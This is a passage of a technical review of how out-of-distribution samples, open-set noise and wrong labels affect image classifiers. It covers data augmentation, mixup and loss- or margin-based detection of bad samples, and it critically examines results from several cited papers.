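More data from the target distribution usually lowers the error, but *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) describes two known exceptions. In "peaking", the error rises to a maximum at a certain sample size before it falls again. In "dipping", it reaches a minimum and then rises. A rise in error as a dataset grows therefore doesn't prove that the added data contains out-of-distribution samples.

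### Networks that treat every sample alike

De Silva and colleagues tested whether image networks, which have hundreds of thousands of parameters, behave in the same way as the one-parameter threshold on a line. They trained the networks on a fixed number of target images plus a growing number of OOD images, minimising the plain average loss, and measured the error on target images only. They repeated nearly every experiment ten times with different random draws. They also made sure that the rotated and blurred OOD images weren't altered copies of target images in the training set, because such copies would have been a form of augmentation.

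The networks were a small convolutional network with 120,000 weights (SmallConv) and two wide residual networks, one with 10 layers (WRN-10-2) and one with 16 (WRN-16-4). PACS and DomainNet are image datasets that show the same kinds of object in several styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches.

| Target task | OOD samples | Target samples | Network | Target error as OOD samples increase |
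|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird or cat (CIFAR-10) | The same classes, rotated | 100 | SmallConv, WRN-10-2 | Falls for small angles; falls, then rises for large ones |
| Frog or horse (CIFAR-10) | The same classes, blurred | 100 | WRN-10-2 | Falls for slight blur; falls, then rises for strong blur |
| One pair of CIFAR-10 classes | Another pair of classes | 100 | SmallConv, WRN-10-2 | Falls, then rises in the three main examples |
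| Ten digits (MNIST) | Rotated digits | 100 | SmallConv | Falls, then rises for larger angles |
| Dog, elephant or horse in photographs (PACS) | Sketches | 30 | WRN-16-4 | Falls, then rises |
| Bird or plane in photographs (DomainNet) | Other styles | 50 | WRN-16-4 | Similar to PACS |
| Ten classes of CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 100 | WRN-10-2 | Falls throughout |

As in the example on the line, mildly altered images only help, while strongly altered ones help at first and then hurt as more are added. The amount of contamination needed to do harm varies. For birds and cats rotated by 60° or 135°, WRN-10-2 had a higher error with 20 OOD images per target image than with fewer. For SmallConv and a rotation of 135°, the error with 50 OOD images per target image was higher than with none.

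Adding ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10 lowered the error steadily, though more slowly than adding the same number of CIFAR-10 pictures would have. Samples from a different source therefore don't necessarily do harm.

In the experiments with pairs of classes, the target task might be to tell birds from cats, while the OOD samples are ships and trucks. The network has only two outputs, so the ships are in effect labeled as one animal and the trucks as the other. In the terms used here, this is open-set noise, but with a consistent pattern. Surprisingly, small numbers of these samples help, possibly because learning to tell ships from trucks teaches the network about edges and shapes, which are also useful for telling animals apart.

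As in the calculation, the dip fades when there are more target samples. De Silva and colleagues varied the number of target samples for digits rotated by 30° and for a harder DomainNet task with 40 kinds of animal, in which the OOD samples were quick doodles. The error dipped before it rose when there were few target samples, but with many, the dip was weaker or absent and the error could rise from the start. For birds and cats with ships and trucks, the dip was present at 50, 100 and 200 target samples, though variation between runs made it hard to see at 50.

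These training sets are tiny. The two-class experiments use 50 training images per class and the digit experiments use 10, while the full CIFAR-10 has 5,000. The main version of the 40-animal DomainNet task has five target images per class, and the network misclassifies about 85% of the test images, compared with 97.5% for guessing. OOD samples help most when training data is this scarce, so the experiments don't show that a few of them would help in a dataset of ordinary size.

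The contamination levels at which the rotation experiments showed the clearest harm are also unusually high, at 20 or 50 OOD samples for every in-distribution one. The WebVision classes that Albert and colleagues checked had roughly one OOD image for every three others. Ratios of 20 or 50 to one are plausible when someone adds thousands of images from elsewhere to a few dozen photographs of their own, but not in a large dataset that happens to include some OOD images.

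It is hard to tell which side of the minimum a dataset is on without knowing which samples are OOD. The training loss doesn't help, since the network may fit both kinds of sample well. In other tests from the same paper, the error still rose despite augmentation, pre-training and hyperparameter tuning. Weighting the two kinds of sample differently prevented the rise, but this required knowing which samples were OOD.

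### Why the standard bound misses the dip

Learning theory already had a formula for training on a mixture of two distributions. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper bound on the target error that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When every sample gets the same weight, the version that De Silva and colleagues quote simplifies to

target error ≤ lowest achievable error + 4C/√(n + m) + 2d × m/(n + m)

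Here C grows with the flexibility of the classifier and the confidence required, and d measures how far apart the two distributions are. The middle term corresponds to the variance and the last term to the bias, so one might expect their sum to fall and then rise.

The bound is always lowest either with no OOD samples or with an unlimited number of them. In terms of the OOD share r, its two terms are 4C√((1 − r)/n) and 2dr. As r grows, the first term falls slowly at first and then faster and faster, while the second rises in a straight line. Their sum bends downwards like an arch, so its lowest point is at one of its ends, where r is 0 or approaches 1.

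In the exact solution for the line, the error added by the shift grows with r², so it is almost nothing when r is small. In the bound it grows with r, so the first OOD sample adds as much as any other. The bound is valid, but it has to hold for every pair of distributions at a given distance, including those for which even small amounts of contamination are as harmful as possible.

The bound is also very loose. For the example with 100 target samples and no OOD samples, the bound at 95% confidence is about 255% (calculated from the formula with all its constants), although the true error is 31% and no error rate can exceed 100%. De Silva and colleagues found that the bound's shape roughly follows that of the true error when the shift is large, but in that case the true error has no dip for the bound to miss.

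Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, also found that the classical approach puts the optimum at one extreme or the other. They studied synthetic data, meaning training samples produced by a generative model, which are OOD to the extent that the model is imperfect. To get a better bound, they ignored the randomness of individual synthetic samples and treated the generator as if it supplied an unlimited number, with a weight that controls its influence. The resulting bound is U-shaped, and the optimal ratio of synthetic to real data depends on the distance between the two.

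They tested this on the task of outlining lesions in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The training set had 100 real scans, or about 4,500 image slices, and they added between a quarter and eight times as much synthetic data. Adding more real data kept lowering the validation loss. Adding synthetic data lowered it until there was about twice as much synthetic as real data, and then raised it. When they stopped training the generator early so that its images stayed noisier, the U-shaped loss curve became sharper. These results independently support the shape of the curve, on a larger training set and a practical problem.

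The size of the benefit is harder to interpret, because the generator was trained on the rest of the scans from the same source, so its images carried information from many real scans outside the 100. Ordinary OOD samples don't contain such information about the target distribution. The theory also isn't precise enough to choose the ratio in advance. With the original pixel values it predicted an optimum of 1.96, close to what the experiment found, but when the same data were rescaled to unit variance, a common practice, it predicted 0.12.

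*Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the tasks and networks of De Silva and colleagues to test how well networks trained on a mixture of two distributions perform on a third that was absent from training. In one experiment, the training images were upright or rotated by 60°, and the test images were rotated by other angles. As the training set grew, the error fell for test images close to the mixture, but for distant ones it sometimes stayed flat or rose. This is not a replication of De Silva and colleagues' work, because the training set contained no data from the target distribution, but it shows that adding data from other distributions can fail to help in that situation too.

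### Pictures that belong to no class

Open-set noise, such as a lorry labelled "cat", is both out-of-distribution and mislabelled, but it seems to do less harm than a dog labelled "cat".

The best evidence comes from *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021). A network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 reached 77.9% accuracy with symmetric noise on 40% of the labels. The same network reached 88.5% when 40% of the pictures were instead replaced with pictures from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different. Both training sets have 30,000 correctly labelled pictures and 20,000 bad ones, so the gap of more than ten points must come from the kind of bad sample.

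A likely reason is that open-set samples don't contradict the correctly labelled ones. A dog labelled "cat" conflicts with what the network has learned from other dogs, while a lorry labelled "cat" affects its predictions for lorries, which it won't have to classify. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) reports a similar difference for a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. The model learns by comparing pairs of age groups, and mislabelling faces within a pair raised its errors considerably more than including faces from other age groups did.

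If open-set samples do little harm, removing them should bring little benefit. *Forget or Fine-tune?* reports that removing them even lowers accuracy. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 pictures as open-set noise, a network trained on everything reached 95.1% at noise rates of both 30% and 60%. Retraining without the bad pictures gave 93.8% at 30% noise and 91.0% at 60%. The gap was much larger when the data had both 30% open-set noise and 30% wrong labels. Training on everything then gave 89.3%, compared with 75.6% after removal.

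The paper doesn't fully explain these figures. It describes open-set pictures as replacing CIFAR-10 pictures, so doubling their share should have lowered the first network's accuracy, but the accuracy is the same at both rates and equal to what the paper reports for clean data. The retrained networks' results are just as puzzling. Removing 60% of the training set leaves about 20,000 clean pictures whether all or half of the bad ones were open-set, yet the accuracy is 91.0% in one case and 75.6% in the other. With only three runs per setting and one type of network, this is weak evidence that removing open-set samples does harm, but it is a reason to check whether removal helps before assuming that it does.

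### Random labels as protection

Wei, Tao and colleagues also claimed, more surprisingly, that open-set noise can protect a network against ordinary label noise. They took 300,000 random images, none of which belonged to CIFAR-10's classes, and gave each a random CIFAR-10 label. At every step, they trained the network on one batch of CIFAR-10 images and one batch of these extra images. For comparison, they did the same with extra images that did belong to CIFAR-10's classes, also with random labels.

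When the CIFAR-10 labels were clean, adding a small set of open-set images (images from outside CIFAR-10's classes) reduced accuracy, but the harm faded as the set grew. When 40% of the labels were wrong, adding a large enough set made the network more accurate than training without it. Adding images from CIFAR-10's own classes reduced accuracy in both cases.

This need not contradict the finding that many OOD samples are worse than few, because the experiments were set up differently. Here each training step used one batch from either source, so a larger set of extras added variety without taking up a larger share of the training. With a small set, the network trains on the same few pictures repeatedly and can memorise them. De Silva and colleagues let the OOD share grow until OOD samples far outnumbered target samples, and used labels that followed a pattern.

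Wei, Tao and colleagues explain that memorising takes time and capacity. A network that is memorising hundreds of thousands of random labels on irrelevant pictures has less of both left for the wrong labels in its real training set. In support, they show that with more irrelevant pictures, the loss on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures stayed higher late in training, which means that the network had memorised fewer of the wrong labels.

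They turned this into a training method by drawing new random labels for the extra samples in every epoch (one pass through the training data), so the network can never fully memorise them. The table shows the test accuracy of ordinary training without and with this method, averaged over the last five epochs.

| Noise in the training set | CIFAR-10, without → with | CIFAR-100, without → with |
|---|---|---|
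| Symmetric, 20% | 86.9% → 91.1% | 64.9% → 68.8% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 69.5% → 82.5% | 48.6% → 54.1% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 78.3% → 90.0% | 48.8% → 58.6% |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | 68.4% → 85.4% | 53.9% → 62.5% |
| Open-set, 40% | 88.5% → 91.5% | not tested |

The extra images help little without the changing labels. An older method uses the same sort of images but trains the network to give every class an equal probability on them. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, it reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for ordinary training and 86.3% for the method with changing labels.

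Stopping training early gives part of the same benefit. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, the extra samples raised final accuracy from 68.2% to 72.4%. With each network taken at its best epoch, chosen on clean validation images, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.5%, a little over half as large a gain.

The method can be used without knowing which samples in the original dataset are bad. The person training the network only has to know that the extra samples are irrelevant, which is easy because they added them on purpose. If the dataset already contains out-of-distribution samples, someone would have to find them before redrawing their labels every epoch, and their original labels may not be random.

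Wei, Tao and colleagues list this last point as a limitation, since they only tested open-set samples whose labels had nothing to do with the picture. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* found that in web search results, by contrast, the wrong pictures tend to resemble the right ones. A lynx labeled "cat" is much like a cat from a slightly shifted distribution, and might even help a network tell cats from dogs. A wolf labeled "cat" looks like a mislabeled dog, and would probably do about as much harm.

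## Cropping, flipping and stronger augmentation

Augmentation usually makes a network trained on contaminated data more accurate, sometimes much more, even if nobody knows which samples are bad. It can make a bad sample harder to memorise, but it doesn't correct the sample.

### What a new view changes

Standard augmentation commonly pads the 32 by 32 pictures in CIFAR-10 by four pixels on each side. The crop then has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions, and flipping doubles this to 162 possible views. Over 200 epochs, the network sees each view of a picture about once on average. Without augmentation, it would see the same pixels 200 times, and with flipping alone, it would see two versions about 100 times each.

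A network might memorise the wrong label "dog" for a picture of a cat by using the sofa in the background. Cropping shifts the sofa between epochs and sometimes cuts part of it off, so the network has to find a rule that gives "dog" for most of the views. Features that cats share, such as ears and whiskers, mostly survive cropping, and thousands of correctly labelled cats reinforce the link between those features and "cat". Cropping should therefore prolong the early phase of training, when the network predicts the most common label for similar images, before it starts to fit individual errors.

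Augmentation does not change the proportions of mislabelled and OOD images in the dataset. If 60% of the cats are labelled "cat" and 40% "dog", so are their cropped and mirrored copies, and an OOD share of 20% remains 20%. In terms of the example with two classes on a line, new views can reduce the variance but not the bias. When errors are scattered at random, the most common label is usually right and memorisation is the main danger, so augmentation should help. If annotators have labelled every black cat "dog", the cropped copies keep that wrong label.

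Some direct evidence indicates that fresh views keep a network from overfitting its training set. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured how much the weight changes computed from different random batches differ. Without augmentation, the differences were large at first but soon vanished as the network overfitted, since a network that fits every sample has little left to correct. With random augmentation, they persisted late into training. The researchers added no wrong labels, but the same effect should slow the fitting of wrong labels.

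Augmented views help less when they are drawn once and reused than when new ones are drawn throughout training. In *Augmentation Strategies for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Nishi, Ding and colleagues (2021) trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, using a method that also searches for mislabelled samples. The best accuracy was 85.9% without augmentation and 90.9% when one cropped and flipped copy of every picture was added before training. Drawing new views throughout training gave 96.1%, a figure they took from an earlier paper.

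### How much data an augmentation is worth

Geiping and colleagues expressed the benefit of an augmentation as a number of extra samples. They trained networks on subsets of CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, and fitted a smooth curve to the accuracy at different training set sizes, with and without augmentation. If f(n) is the accuracy for n plain pictures and g(n) the accuracy for n augmented ones, the augmentation is worth

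extra samples = N − n, where f(N) = g(n)

One of the augmentations they tested, TrivialAugment, applies a randomly chosen one of 14 changes to a picture's shape or colours, along with cropping and flipping. 50,000 pictures augmented this way were about as useful as 150,000 plain ones.

The benefit of augmentation depends on the size of the dataset. TrivialAugment produces highly varied views, but many look unlike anything in the target distribution. When Geiping and colleagues replaced every picture with a single fixed view of this kind, accuracy fell. With little data, the variety outweighs the distortion, but the advantage shrinks as the number of real pictures grows. Flipping adds less variety and helps less on small datasets, but a mirrored photograph is about as realistic as the original, and the benefit lasts up to about 350,000 pictures. This figure is an extrapolation, because CINIC-10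 has only about 200,000. Wider networks gained more from augmentation than narrow ones.

Augmentation teaches a network that a mirrored cat is still a cat, but it also restrains overfitting in general, which matters most for wrong labels. To separate these effects, Geiping and colleagues used networks designed to give the same answer for a picture and its mirror image. On small and medium-sized training sets, random flips worked better than the built-in symmetry. In another experiment, each of ten classes consisted of rotated copies of a single picture. Cropping improved accuracy considerably, even though it produces views that no rotation could.

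The rate at which augmentation substitutes for new pictures doesn't carry over to a dataset with many wrong labels. Each of 100,000 new pictures would come with its own label, and random errors among those labels would partly cancel out. Augmented views of 50,000 pictures still depend on the original 50,000 labels. If two of the three pictures of a rare kind of cat have the wrong label, new pictures could restore the correct majority, but new views of the same three pictures could not.

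### Cropping and flipping with wrong labels

Pereira, Carneiro and Cordeiro (2022) give the most detailed comparison of augmentations under label noise in *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation*. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The table shows the best test accuracy at any epoch, followed by the test accuracy after the last epoch.

| Noise | No augmentation | Flip | Crop | Crop, translation and shear | All 13 basic transformations |
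|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 72.60 / 62.31 | 78.02 / 68.34 | 82.00 / 75.73 | 82.66 / 81.74 | 64.71 / 61.67 |
| Symmetric, 50% | 62.96 / 39.67 | 68.62 / 44.29 | 76.04 / 54.94 | 75.38 / 70.46 | 51.08 / 47.42 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 41.50 / 18.25 | 48.46 / 18.90 | 58.66 / 27.28 | 55.14 / 46.62 | 10.52 / 10.00 |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 70.30 / 64.64 | 76.32 / 65.05 | 81.48 / 76.41 | 80.69 / 79.40 | 61.46 / 55.49 |

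Their symmetric noise rates count every redrawn label, including those that stay correct by luck, so a stated 50% means that about 45% of the labels are wrong, and 80% means 72%. (The formula they give belongs to the other definition, under which their 97% accuracy on MNIST at a stated 90% would be impossible.)

Cropping improves accuracy in every row, but it doesn't stop memorisation. At 50% noise, accuracy falls by 23 percentage points between the best epoch and the last without augmentation, and by 21 with cropping. At 80% noise, the fall is larger with cropping, 31 points compared with 23, because accuracy starts from a much higher peak. Flipping improves the best accuracy about half as much as cropping does, and at 80% noise it gives almost no improvement by the last epoch.

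At 50% noise, adding translation (sliding the picture) and shear (slanting it) to cropping leaves the best accuracy about the same but raises the final accuracy by more than 15 points. The added transformations seem to delay memorisation without improving what the network learns before it. Accuracy might still collapse after 200 epochs.

Pereira and colleagues found the best epoch by testing on clean images. Someone with a contaminated dataset and no clean images to test on may train until the end, and would then get something closer to the last accuracy. In that case, translation and shear help far more than the best accuracies suggest.

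Combining all 13 transformations is usually worse than using none. The 13 include inverting the colours, reducing the number of shades and inverting only the brightest pixels, and a picture altered in all these ways may be hard to recognise. At 80% noise the network does no better than guessing. At 50% noise its accuracy hardly falls late in training, but only because it never rises above 51%.

An augmentation also has to suit the images. Flipping a picture of a cat still gives a plausible cat, but flipping most digits gives shapes that nobody would write. On MNIST with 50% noise, flipping lowered the best accuracy from 97.16% to 96.06% and the final accuracy from 79.21% to 68.76%. Cropping instead raised them to 99.09% and 98.41%. According to the paper's text, every augmentation improved on the MNIST baseline, but both flipping results are below it.

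The MNIST results also show that a higher peak accuracy doesn't guarantee a higher final accuracy. With 20% noise, random rotation raised the peak from 98.31% to 99.22% but lowered the final accuracy from 96.70% to 91.90%. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each picture, raised the peak to 99.09% and lowered the final accuracy to 80.78%. Pereira and colleagues don't explain these drops. They report a single figure for each setting and no variation between runs, so chance may account for some of the differences, although the 16-point drop with Cutout is hard to attribute to chance alone.

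The study's largest gap is that none of its tables includes a network trained without added noise. Augmentation normally improves accuracy on clean data too, so part of the gain would have appeared anyway. A rough test for special protection against wrong labels is the share of errors that cropping removes at each noise level. At the best epoch, it removes 34% of the errors at 20% noise, 35% at 50% and 29% at 80%. At the last epoch, the shares are 36%, 25% and 11%. The benefit doesn't grow with the noise on either measure. This looks more like augmentation's ordinary benefit than a specific defence, but settling the question would require a comparison with clean labels.

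### Pictures from another distribution

De Silva and colleagues also tried standard augmentation on their bird-versus-cat task, with 100 target pictures and with ships and trucks as OOD samples that were not marked as such. Augmentation lowered the target error overall, but the error still rose as the number of ships and trucks increased.

The example of two classes on a line suggests why. There, the squared error of the threshold is the squared bias plus the variance. If an augmentation makes every sample worth three, as TrivialAugment does at 50,000 pictures, it divides the variance by three and leaves the bias unchanged. The table shows the result, calculated from the earlier formula, for 100 target samples, a shift of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 10.

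| OOD samples | Squared error, no augmentation | Squared error, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| no limit | 2.56 | 2.56 |

Augmentation lowers the error for any number of OOD samples, but the advantage shrinks as their share of the dataset grows. Fewer OOD samples are also useful with augmentation. The number that gives the lowest error falls from about 24 to 7, and the break-even point falls from 64 to 15. The first few OOD samples help by reducing variance, and augmentation already provides much of that reduction.

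The calculation is only an analogy, and the experiment covered one pair of tasks and a very small training set. But cropping probably cannot solve the problem, because a cropped ship labelled "bird" still trains the network to label ships as birds. The rise disappeared only when De Silva and colleagues combined augmentation with separate weights for samples they knew to be OOD.

Augmentation can help more when the training pictures show the right things but in a slightly different style from the test pictures. Geiping and colleagues trained networks on CINIC-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10, whose pictures were processed differently. Strong augmentation helped more on CIFAR-10 than on pictures from CINIC-10. With more than 75,000 training pictures, even replacing each one with a single distorted version improved the result. When the CIFAR-10 pictures had added blur, noise and other damage,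 strong augmentation helped more than adding any number of undamaged training pictures.

A likely reason is that varied distortions make the training data cover more of what the network will encounter. This only works if the labels are right for the target task, as when a blurred photograph of a frog is labelled "frog". If any OOD samples are known, it is therefore worth looking at a few before relying on augmentation against them. Augmentation can imitate differences in lighting or sharpness, but not in subject.

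### Mixing pictures

Cropping and flipping alter one picture at a time and keep its label. Mixup, a method from 2017, blends two pictures and their labels. If xᵢ and xⱼ are two training pictures, written as lists of pixel values, and yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, the network trains on

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew each time. With λ = 0.7, a cat and a frog become a picture that is 70% cat and 30% frog, and the label is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "frog".

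Mixing dilutes wrong labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong and examples are paired at random, both labels are wrong in 4% of pairs, one is wrong in 32%, and neither is wrong in 64%. The share of training targets that are entirely wrong therefore falls from 20% to 4%, but the share containing some error rises from 20% to 36%. On average, wrong labels still get 20% of the weight.

Mixup also makes memorisation harder. If a network has learned to label one picture of a cat as "dog", this helps little when that picture is blended with a picture of a frog, and later with one of a lorry. To fit the wrong label, the network's output for "dog" would have to vary in proportion to the cat picture's share of every blend. A smooth rule shared by many pictures can do this more easily than an exception for a single picture.

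Nishi and colleagues compiled results from earlier papers that show a large benefit from mixup. On CIFAR-10 at 50% symmetric noise, ordinary training reached a best accuracy of 79.4% and a final accuracy of 57.9%, while mixup reached 87.1% and 77.6%. At 80% noise, the final accuracy was 26.1% for ordinary training and 46.7% for mixup. The figures come from different papers, so differences in the networks or training may contribute to the gap.

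Pereira and colleagues found that mixup works much better with cropping. At 50% noise, mixup alone ended at 42.66%, slightly above the 39.67% without augmentation. Cropping alone ended at 54.94%, and the two together at 73.93%. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another, also improved with cropping, from 51.75% to 71.03%, so it makes sense to keep cropping when adding mixup to a training program.

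Mixup, cropping and AutoAugment (a set of stronger transformations selected by an automatic search) together gave the highest peak accuracy at 50% noise among the combinations that did not search for mislabelled samples. Accuracy peaked at 80.35% and ended at 75.34%. Pereira and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 177.84%, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 8% to 23% on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise.

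Random mixing also spreads wrong labels to correctly labelled pictures. *SelectMix* (2025) tries to avoid this by looking for suspicious samples and mixing each one with pictures that the model confidently assigns to the class the sample seems to belong to. This gives up the main convenience of augmentation, which is that it can be used without knowing which samples are bad.

### Weak views for judging, strong views for training

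Many methods for noisy labels treat a sample as suspicious if its loss stays high. Strong augmentation can interfere with these methods, since a correctly labelled picture of a cat may have a high loss only because it is so distorted.

Nishi and colleagues proposed judging each sample's label from a weak view, which is only cropped and flipped, and training the network on a strong view, which AutoAugment has altered further. They tested several combinations of these views within DivideMix, a method that sorts samples by their loss and replaces the labels of the suspicious ones. The table shows the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

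| Views for judging and training | 20% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 85.9% | 27.6% |
| The same weak view for both | 96.1% | 76.0% |
| The same strong view for both | 96.5% | 70.5% |
| Two different weak views | 96.3% | 36.1% |
| Two different strong views | 96.5% | 81.8% |
| Weak for judging, strong for training | 96.3% | 91.9% |

At 20% noise, the choice of augmentation hardly matters as long as there is some. At 90%, combining weak and strong views gives much higher accuracy than the alternatives, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Accuracy drops from 76% to 36% when one weak view is replaced with two different weak views, which seems a small change. The paper doesn't explain the drop and reports no repeated runs, so results at this noise level may depend heavily on chance.

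The timing of strong augmentation also matters. On CIFAR-10, DivideMix warms up with ten epochs of fairly ordinary training before it starts separating correctly labelled samples from mislabelled ones. With 90% noise, strong augmentation during the warm-up reduced the best accuracy from 91.9% to 35.3%. Nishi and colleagues found that too much augmentation at this stage raised the loss on correctly labelled samples and lowered it on mislabelled ones, which made the two groups harder to separate. At noise rates of 50% and below, strong augmentation during the warm-up did no harm and sometimes helped slightly. Few real datasets have close to 90% noise, so this problem should be uncommon in practice.

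AutoAugment's makers selected its transformations by accuracy on a small labelled part of the dataset, so the method may seem to require clean data. Nishi and colleagues therefore also tried RandAugment, a simpler method with two settings. With little tuning, it reached 89.6% accuracy at 90% noise, nearly matching AutoAugment.

Strong augmentation also improves ordinary training with no attempt to identify bad samples. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, it raised the best accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% and the final accuracy from 82.7% to 85.1%. Accuracy still fell by about as much late in training. On CIFAR-100, the improvement was one percentage point or less.

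Researchers disagree about how far simple measures can replace the more complicated methods. Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, argue that ordinary training can outperform these methods if it combines augmentation with other common techniques, such as reducing the size of the training steps over time and averaging the network's weights. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, however, DivideMix did much better than any augmentation used alone, reaching 94.8% at 50% noise. But that comparison favours DivideMix, which trained for 300 epochs instead of 200, with steps that became ten times smaller halfway through. Pereira and colleagues mention no such reduction for ordinary training.

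### A theory of when augmentation fails

Zheng and Teng are much more negative about augmentation. In their preprint, they call it an "uncertainty amplifier" and conclude that its risks under label noise may outweigh its benefits. They ran no experiments of their own and base their argument on a series of theorems and their reading of the results by Pereira and colleagues.

The central theorem extends their upper bound on the loss to augmented data. Apart from constant factors, the loss exceeds the lowest one achievable on clean data by at most

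1/√K + σdₓ + ησd_y

where K is the number of training steps, η the noise rate and σ a limit on how quickly the loss can change. The average distance between a picture and its augmented view is dₓ, and d_y is the average distance between a wrong label and the right one. Without augmentation, dₓ is zero and the middle term disappears.

From this they derive a limit on the noise rate. If the loss may exceed its ideal value by at most ε, the noise rate has to satisfy

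η < (ε − σdₓ)/(σd_y)

For instance, with ε = 0.5 and σ = d_y = 1, the limit is 50% without augmentation. If augmentation moves the pictures by an average distance of 0.2, the limit drops to 30%. Zheng and Teng interpret this as a loss of tolerance to noise.

But a higher upper bound on the loss doesn't show that the loss itself is higher, since the loss may be below its bound. To show that augmentation does harm, one would need a lower bound on the loss with augmentation that exceeds the loss without it. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that a related pair of bounds doesn't show which of the two losses is larger.

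The theory also cannot represent the benefit of augmentation. Zheng and Teng count n training samples however many views the network sees, because views of the same picture aren't independent. That is legitimate in a proof, but it means that augmentation only adds a term for distortion. The exchange rates that Geiping and colleagues measured show that the views have value even though they aren't independent samples.

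Distance is a poor measure of how harmful a transformation is, so a bound that depends only on distance can't reliably separate harmless transformations from harmful ones. Shifting a photograph of a cat by a few pixels can change almost every pixel value, which makes dₓ large, but the picture still shows a cat. Mirroring a handwritten 2 may change fewer pixels and do more damage.

Zheng and Teng also offer two conditions for deciding when augmentation fails. They compare the best classifier for the noisy labels with the best one for the true labels, and ask whether augmentation increases the distance between the two. Under the first condition, it does if the views lie far enough from the original pictures relative to a safety margin. This makes sense for mirrored digits, but the definition of the margin assumes that every classifier misclassifies a picture once a view lies beyond it, which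 isn't true when a picture of a cat has only been shifted to the left.

The second condition can never be met, although Zheng and Teng describe their conditions as loose. This is true of both the version meant to show that augmentation helps and the version meant to show that it hurts. The condition compares two average distances between a classifier's outputs, which are assumed to lie between 0 and some maximum v. Each distance is at most v, so the two can differ by at most v. The theorem requires them to differ by at least 2v plus the average outputs on the original and augmented pictures.

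They advise against any augmentation when the labels are noisy and the network will face distributions absent from its training data. They argue that augmentation makes the training distributions more alike, which makes the best classifier for each of them harder to find. The supporting theorem gives a minimum probability that a classifier lies at least a distance ε from the best one. It is stated for any ε, including values greater than the largest distance the theory allows. For those values the probability is zero, but the theorem's minimum is above zero when there are three or more similar distributions, so the theorem must be missing a condition.

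Augmentation improved performance in most of Pereira and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although Zheng and Teng write that it reduced performance in most cases. For these experiments, the tables contain 321 combinations of an augmentation with a dataset and noise setting. The best accuracy is lower than without augmentation in 19 of them (6%), and nearly half of these 19 involve all the basic transformations at once. The last accuracy is lower in 51 (16%), of which 27 are on MNIST.

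More distortion also raises accuracy up to a point and then lowers it, which isn't the order that a penalty for distance would suggest. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, final accuracy is 39.67% without augmentation, 54.94% with cropping, 70.46% with cropping, translation and shear, and 47.42% with all the basic transformations. Geiping and colleagues found a similar pattern on data without added noise.

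Zheng and Teng's claim that augmentation helps less against errors that depend on the picture is better supported. Pereira and colleagues tested this only on Clothing1M, a collection of a million pictures from shopping sites. Cropping, CutMix and AutoAugment together raised accuracy there from 70.30% to 71.85%, a much smaller gain than on CIFAR-10. Adding AutoAugment to DivideMix raised accuracy from 74.32% to 75.12% when DivideMix used mixup, but lowered it from 72.63% to 69.95% when it used CutMix.

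Dataset size and pretraining, as well as the type of error, may explain the small gain. Clothing1M is 20 times as large as CIFAR-10, and the network had already trained on ImageNet, so augmentation probably had less variance to remove. Training on the same pictures with the same augmentations, once with human errors and once with simulated ones, could separate these explanations.

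## Finding bad samples, then removing or relabelling them

Unlike augmentation, removal and relabelling require identifying which samples are likely to be bad. To avoid checking every sample by hand, most detection methods train a network on the contaminated data and flag samples whose labels disagree with its predictions. This works because networks tend to learn shared patterns before they memorise individual labels. But sometimes the network is wrong rather than the label, and no detector separates the two cases perfectly.

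### High loss and low margin

The simplest detector computes the training loss of every sample and flags the samples with the highest loss. The loss on a mislabelled sample falls once the network memorises the label, so a detector that uses only the losses at the end of training misses many errors.

Averaging each sample's loss over all epochs helps to find wrong labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared this average with the loss at the end of training, using CIFAR-10 labels from online workers. Each picture's label was the majority vote of three, which is wrong for 9% of the pictures. Each detector flagged as many pictures as there were wrong labels. The loss at the end of training missed 34% of the wrong labels, and the average loss missed 26%.

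A high loss can also mean that a correctly labelled picture is hard to recognise. Suppose a network gives the labels of two pictures a probability of 30% each, so both pictures have a loss of 1.2. The first is an unusual cat labelled "cat", and the network divides the remaining 70% into small shares among nine other classes. The second is an ordinary cat labelled "dog", and the network gives "cat" 60%. The second label is much more suspicious, but the losses are equal because the loss depends only on the probability of the given label.

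The margin takes the strongest rival into account:

margin = score of the given label − highest score of any other label

The scores are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. In the example, the margin is about 1.4 for the unusual cat and −0.7 for the mislabelled one. The area under the margin (AUM), a method from 2020, averages the margin over the epochs, so a negative margin early in training still lowers the average after the network has memorised the label. AUM tends to wrongly flag correctly labelled pictures that look like another class, such as a husky labelled "dog" in a dataset that also has wolves.

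Loss and margin only rank the samples. Someone still has to decide how many to flag, which requires an estimate of the noise rate.

### Confident learning

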